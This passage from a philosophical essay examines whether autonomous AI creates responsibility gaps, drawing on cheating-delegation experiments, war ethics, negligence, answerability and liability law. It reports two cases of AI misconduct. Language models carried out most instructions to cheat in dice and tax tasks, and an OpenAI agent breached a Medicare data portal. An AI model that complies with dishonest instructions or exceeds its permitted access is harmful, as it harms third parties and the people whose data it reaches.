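| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among the roughly half who did. The researchers explain the results by saying that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without having to tell the machine to cheat. The 15% figure may exaggerate the effect, since the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted anyone who chose less than full accuracy as at least partly cheating.

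The vagueness of the instructions seems to matter more than the fact that a machine receives them. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat at dice more than they asked people to. In a similar experiment on tax, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85%. People and machines differed more in how often they obeyed. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other language models of that generation carried out about 95% of them in the dice task and about 60% in the tax task.

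The experiments make Königs's argument less reassuring. He shows that we could justly blame people who misuse machines, and the experiments suggest that we may have to do so more often. They don't reveal a responsibility gap, because the participants who cheated did so on purpose. They also don't show that blame would fail to deter these participants, since the payment rules included no penalty for cheating.

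### Responsibility in war

Königs finds two arguments in Sparrow's appeal to just war. The first is that the accepted rules of war can't operate without a responsible person. Those rules require armies to attack only military targets, keep the unintended harm they foresee in proportion to the military advantage, and use the least harmful means available.

Königs replies that an army can follow all three rules even if nobody is responsible for what its weapons do. A drone attack on a hospital breaks the rules whether or not anyone is to blame, and an attack that destroys a weapons factory without excessive harm follows them even if nobody would have been to blame for a mistake. Königs seems right about what the rules require. Sparrow could still object that rules achieve little unless someone can enforce them, but that repeats the worry about incentives.

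The second argument is that responsibility is a rule of war in its own right. Sparrow thinks we owe it to our enemies that someone accept responsibility for killing them, and that otherwise we treat them "like vermin". Königs answers that sending a message of respect matters much less than saving even one life. He also thinks we can show respect in other ways, such as by putting up monuments or observing a minute of silence. Sparrow himself accepts that such killing expresses disrespect only by convention, so Königs thinks we should change the convention if the weapons do enough good. Lauwaert and Oimann make a similar point about funerals, which affirm the value of the dead without naming a culprit.

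The suggestion about silence is unconvincing. A general could observe a minute of silence after a massacre, and the families of the dead would still want to know who decided on the attack and why. Königs's better reply is that the most powerful way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons. But that depends on whether the weapons would kill fewer civilians, which Königs doesn't argue.

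### Whether a gap must be a problem

Champagne thinks that Königs's position contradicts itself. A hurricane far out at sea may be no problem for anyone, but a calamity is bad by definition, and Champagne argues that a responsibility gap is like a calamity. Responsibility is good because it helps us discourage harm, and a gap is a lack of responsibility, so anyone who admits that there is a gap has admitted that there is a problem. Champagne adds that the contradiction would be obvious if Matthias had called the gap "the responsibility problem".

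Whether this works depends on what Königs means by a gap. His definition includes the moral claim that blaming anyone would be unjust, but not the claim that this is bad, which doesn't follow. When a patient dies despite excellent surgery, it would be unjust to blame the surgeon, but we don't wish she had been drunk so that we could blame someone. Königs himself finds it odd to want more blameworthiness in the world just to satisfy people's desire to blame. Similarly, it is good to have courts that can convict criminals, but it isn't bad when they have nobody to convict because there was no crime.

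Königs also anticipated the objection. He accepts that one could define a gap as a case in which it would be appropriate to hold someone responsible but nobody is, which would make gaps a problem by definition. He says his claim would then be that responsibility gaps don't exist. Champagne quotes this and says he would count it as progress if Königs made the switch. This part of their dispute is therefore mostly about words. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) compares the definitions in use and concludes that the concept is defective and that philosophers should split it in two.

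### Gaps worth having

Danaher goes further than Königs and welcomes some gaps. His examples are tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something important, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. The doctor can pretend that the choice isn't tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or hand it to someone else, who then bears the distress. Danaher argues that a machine could make the decision without suffering, but that we benefit from this only if we stop insisting that a human be responsible for it. He limits the proposal to tragic choices and reliable systems, and he warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

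The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision doesn't reduce one's responsibility for it. If hospital managers would be responsible for dividing a budget badly themselves, they shouldn't escape responsibility by letting a machine divide it. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making it oneself would not have been. He also thinks it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice, whoever makes it.

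The second reply is more persuasive, but it undercuts the idea that the machine creates a gap. If the doctor wouldn't deserve blame for choosing between the two patients, then the machine's autonomy isn't the reason nobody deserves blame when the machine chooses. By Königs's definition, there is no responsibility gap in that case, although using the machine may still spare the doctor some guilt.

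## Harm without carelessness: negligence and moral luck, 2022 to 2026

Königs's plausibility constraint leaves one kind of case in dispute, in which an autonomous system causes harm even though everyone behind it took proper care. Such cases can arise because taking proper care doesn't mean removing every risk.

Two firms each run 5 million trips in self-driving cars. Without further testing, each can expect 0.5 deaths. Testing that costs $2 million would cut this to 0.1. Learned Hand, an American judge, proposed in 1947 that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If we value preventing a death at $10 million, the testing prevents $4 million of harm, so a firm that skipped it would be negligent. Both firms do the testing. Removing the last 0.1 deaths would cost another $3 million and prevent only $1 million of harm, so Hand's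 rule doesn't require it.

Each firm still has about a 9.5% chance of at least one death (1 − e^−0.1). One firm has a death and the other doesn't. The unlucky firm could foresee the death rate but not this particular death, since the chance of a death on any given trip was 1 in 50 million.

Some people will think $10 million is too low. If we value preventing a death at more than $30 million, the firms must also take the second precaution. That would make these deaths rarer but wouldn't eliminate them, because some further precaution will usually cost too much.

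A third firm that skips the testing would have a 61% chance of killing nobody, so it may well end up with a better record than the unlucky careful firm. In the case of the two drunk drivers, bad luck seemed to make a guilty person guiltier, but here it would have to make an innocent firm guilty, which is much harder to believe.

### An accident or a gap

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that some harms are blameless. Where blame is appropriate, they think it falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, compare such indirect blame to blaming people for what they do when drunk, since they could have stayed sober. Likewise, the third firm could have found the fault in its car months before an accident, whereas the careful firms have no such earlier failure.

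Both papers conclude that there are no responsibility gaps, partly because they, like Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, don't count a blameless accident as a gap. Huzeyfe Demirtas uses the term in a sense closer to Matthias's, and argues in *AI Responsibility Gap* (2025) that the gap exists but is neither new nor a problem. All these writers could agree that the careful firm did nothing wrong.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think we should worry instead about "control gaps". A self-driving car controls where it goes, but it may not respond to moral considerations as a good driver would, or even imitate such a driver well enough to keep the risk acceptable. Their later paper argues for a duty to close these gaps, for example through safety engineering or human control. This focus is useful because the third firm has a control gap from its first trip, so a regulator could act before anyone dies, but it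 offers less to the family of the person the careful firm's car killed.

It is also unclear whether the car's autonomy is the reason nobody is to blame. Kneer and Christen mention a driver whose wheel comes off although she drives responsibly and has the car checked regularly. She is blameless even though the wheel is not autonomous. If the careful firm's remaining risk is like hers, Königs would say there is no responsibility gap.

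The contrast between ordinary code and neural networks, which suggested an answer to Königs's first challenge, can also be put in terms of cost. Suppose removing the remaining fault would cost $500,000 in ordinary code but $3 million in a network. Under Hand's test, the firm would then have to fix the code but not the network. It would still have to justify using the network, because if ordinary code would have driven just as well, choosing the network was itself careless.

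Ordinary people also seem to trace blame back to design. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, reports two experiments about a patient who dies because a hospital system wrongly gives them low priority. The second experiment varied whether the system reliably followed the reasons people thought decisive and whether its behaviour could be traced to someone who understood it. Failures of design shifted blame towards the hospital's IT staff and board, but had no significant effect on how responsible the 520 participants thought the nurse or the system was. The effects were small, explaining roughly 2% and 3% of the variation in ratings. They fit the idea of indirect blame, though the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept that a death was nobody's fault if the design had been as good as anyone could ask.

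### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who hears of it will be sorry, but the driver will also feel what Williams called agent-regret, because he was the one who hit the child. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) quotes Williams as saying of the driver that there is "something special about his relation to this happening". We would try to console the driver, but we would think less of him if he cheered up at once.

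Trystan Goetze concludes that people can have a duty to take responsibility for harm without being to blame for it. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even if they did nothing wrong. Goetze calls their relation to the child's behaviour "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one's agency ends and something else's begins. Software developers are entangled with a learning system because they choose its training data, set its goals and decide when to stop training it. If the system harms someone, they should apologise, explain what happened, try to make amends and improve the system.

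These are sensible things to ask of the careful firm, but entanglement is a doubtful reason for asking them. Goetze thinks the duty is stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity. An engineer who lives for her work would then owe the victim's family more than a colleague who does the same job only for the salary. It is also fairly clear that the firm put cars on the road knowing roughly how many people they would kill, and that someone else bore the risk. That seems a better reason for the firm to help the family than any uncertainty about its agency.

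In *AI and Responsibility* (2025), Maximilian Kiener asks for less than Goetze and gives a more exact condition. Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The lorry driver meets this condition because he hit a pedestrian, and drivers are obliged to guard against that. He therefore owes the family an account of what he did, even if he can only say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Kiener thinks they are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it.

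David Shoemaker, whose three senses of responsibility many writers in this debate use, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgment. Kiener's argument that the driver is answerable draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you promised to take your children to the beach and couldn't, your reason for taking them remains, so you should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Likewise, the driver's reason for protecting pedestrians remains when he fails to protect one. The next best thing he can do is face the family. If he walked away, he would be treating the child's death as no concern of his.

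The argument gives good reason to think the driver owes the family something. It is less certain that he owes them an answer in particular, since he might show the same respect by paying for the funeral, or by staying away if they asked him to.

When a vehicle drives itself, many people may be in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear weather. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither choice alone would cause a crash, but together they do. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and so must any testers, regulators and consultants who contributed.

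Kiener therefore says that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. But questioning everyone responsible is impractical, and questioning only a few would be arbitrary. He suggests that someone could solve this problem by volunteering to answer. A firm could also appoint a person in advance to speak to victims, though the family may learn little from someone who never worked on the car.

On this view, who must answer for a harm depends heavily on luck. In another example, Dan's settings make the car accelerate and crash, but if they hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same. Kiener says that only Dan must answer for the crash. Similarly, the two careful firms took the same risk, but only the one whose car killed someone owes a family an answer. This is easier to accept than moral luck about blame, because an honest answer may show that the firm did nothing wrong.

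### Whether an answer is enough

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes Matthias's worry as one about gaps in "moral culpability", while *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that Kiener is concerned with an obligation to explain and justify. Matthias and Kiener can therefore both be right about the same accident, since someone may be obliged to explain it even if no one is morally culpable.

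Kiener anticipates this objection and replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but we don't call that a gap. If people reliably answered for the harm their machines cause, he doesn't see why we would also need blame, except where their answers revealed a fault. He leaves it to believers in gaps to explain what would still be missing.

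This reply is much the same as Königs's challenge to say why responsibility gaps are a problem. It is strong when the firm was careful, as it is when an excellent surgeon's patient dies anyway, but weaker when firms control the evidence. A family told only that the engineers did their best cannot know whether this is true, so a duty to answer is worth much more if someone independent can check the answer.

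### Can a neural network's maker be negligent?

So far the argument has assumed that we can tell careful makers from careless ones. Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025), in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, doubt this. One of their examples is a spam filter that catches an email containing a child's positive HIV test. The parent never learns the result, and the child dies untreated. In outline, they argue:

1. Developers are negligent only if they fail to prevent harm they could have foreseen.
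2. A neural network starts with random settings and learns from random batches of data. It ends up in one of a vast number of possible states, and then meets inputs that may differ from its training data.
3. So nobody can separate its foreseeable outputs from its unforeseeable ones.
4. So developers are responsible either for everything the network does or for nothing.
5. The same is true of people, who also begin with partly random genes and learn from experiences in no predictable order.
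6. So neural networks create no responsibility gap that we didn't already have.

The title refers to a thought experiment by Alfred Mele. Diana, who knows the laws of nature and the state of the whole universe, creates a zygote so that the person it becomes will do a certain thing thirty years later. Søgaard and Stamatiou think Diana is to blame for what he does, because she could foresee it. They then replace Diana with an ordinary programmer and the zygote with a network of 80 billion parameters. The programmer can't work out what the network will do, so that reason for blaming her no longer applies.

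Søgaard and Stamatiou agree with Tigard that there is no new gap, but disagree with his reasoning. Tigard compared opaque machines with people who can't give their real reasons. Søgaard and Stamatiou say that people are *more* opaque, since we can at least print out a network's numbers. They object that if we hold designers to account afterwards, as Tigard suggests, we still need to know which of the network's harms to hold against them. They also object that fixing a network after it fails doesn't stop developers from releasing unsafe ones. The second objection is good, but the first depends on step 3.

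The argument goes wrong at step 3. Søgaard and Stamatiou call an event foreseeable if most people would give it a high probability. By that standard, even the firm that skipped its testing couldn't have foreseen a death, because the chance on each trip was only 1 in 10 million. But, as Köhler, Roughley and Sauer argued, people can be at fault without having foreseen the exact harm, if they should have known of a risk and could have reduced it at a reasonable cost. Søgaard and Stamatiou themselves say that risk estimates for machines "can be empirically tested and iteratively improved". If so, we can distinguish a firm that expects 0.5 deaths from one that expects 0.1, and can blame the first without blaming the second.

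They could reply that no firm would know its rate so exactly, and in practice this is a serious problem. To be 95% confident from deaths alone that the risk is no higher than 1 in 50 million per trip, a firm would need about 150 million trips without a death, 30 times as many as it plans. It would have to estimate the risk from near misses, minor crashes and simulations, and the estimate could become outdated as roads and traffic changed. This uncertainty makes negligence harder to judge, but it is also a reason to start with a few cars and watch them closely, and a firm that didn't do so would be careless.

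Step 5 also counts against the argument. If we couldn't separate foreseeable from unforeseeable harm for people either, we would have to blame sober drivers for all their accidents or excuse drunk drivers for all of theirs. We have better reason to reject step 3 than to accept either result.

Søgaard and Stamatiou find the same dilemma in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard helping a passenger onto a train knocked a package from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the blast knocked over some scales that injured a woman standing some distance away. New York's highest court ruled four to three that the railway wasn't liable. As they present the case, the majority would make wrongdoers liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm, and the minority for everything that followed from their negligence. They think the majority's rule is unworkable for neural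 networks, so the choice is between no accountability and full responsibility for developers.

The case doesn't support this. The majority's rule concerns the *type* of harm, and a pedestrian's death is the type anyone would expect from a faulty self-driving car. The minority's rule applies to "a negligent wrongdoer", so it doesn't cover a firm that took proper care. Both rules would let us hold the third firm liable for a death that its testing would have prevented, but neither gives us a reason to blame the careful firm.

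### Paying without fault

Strict liability can make a firm pay for harm even if it was careful. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that they took reasonable care. The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must show that a product was defective but don't have to show that its maker was careless, though a well-tested car might not count as defective. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

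In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Whether OpenAI was negligent depends not just on the breach but on what it should have known about the agent and which safeguards it could reasonably have added. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. If OpenAI knew sooner, people decided to wait, and the agent's autonomy doesn't excuse the delay.
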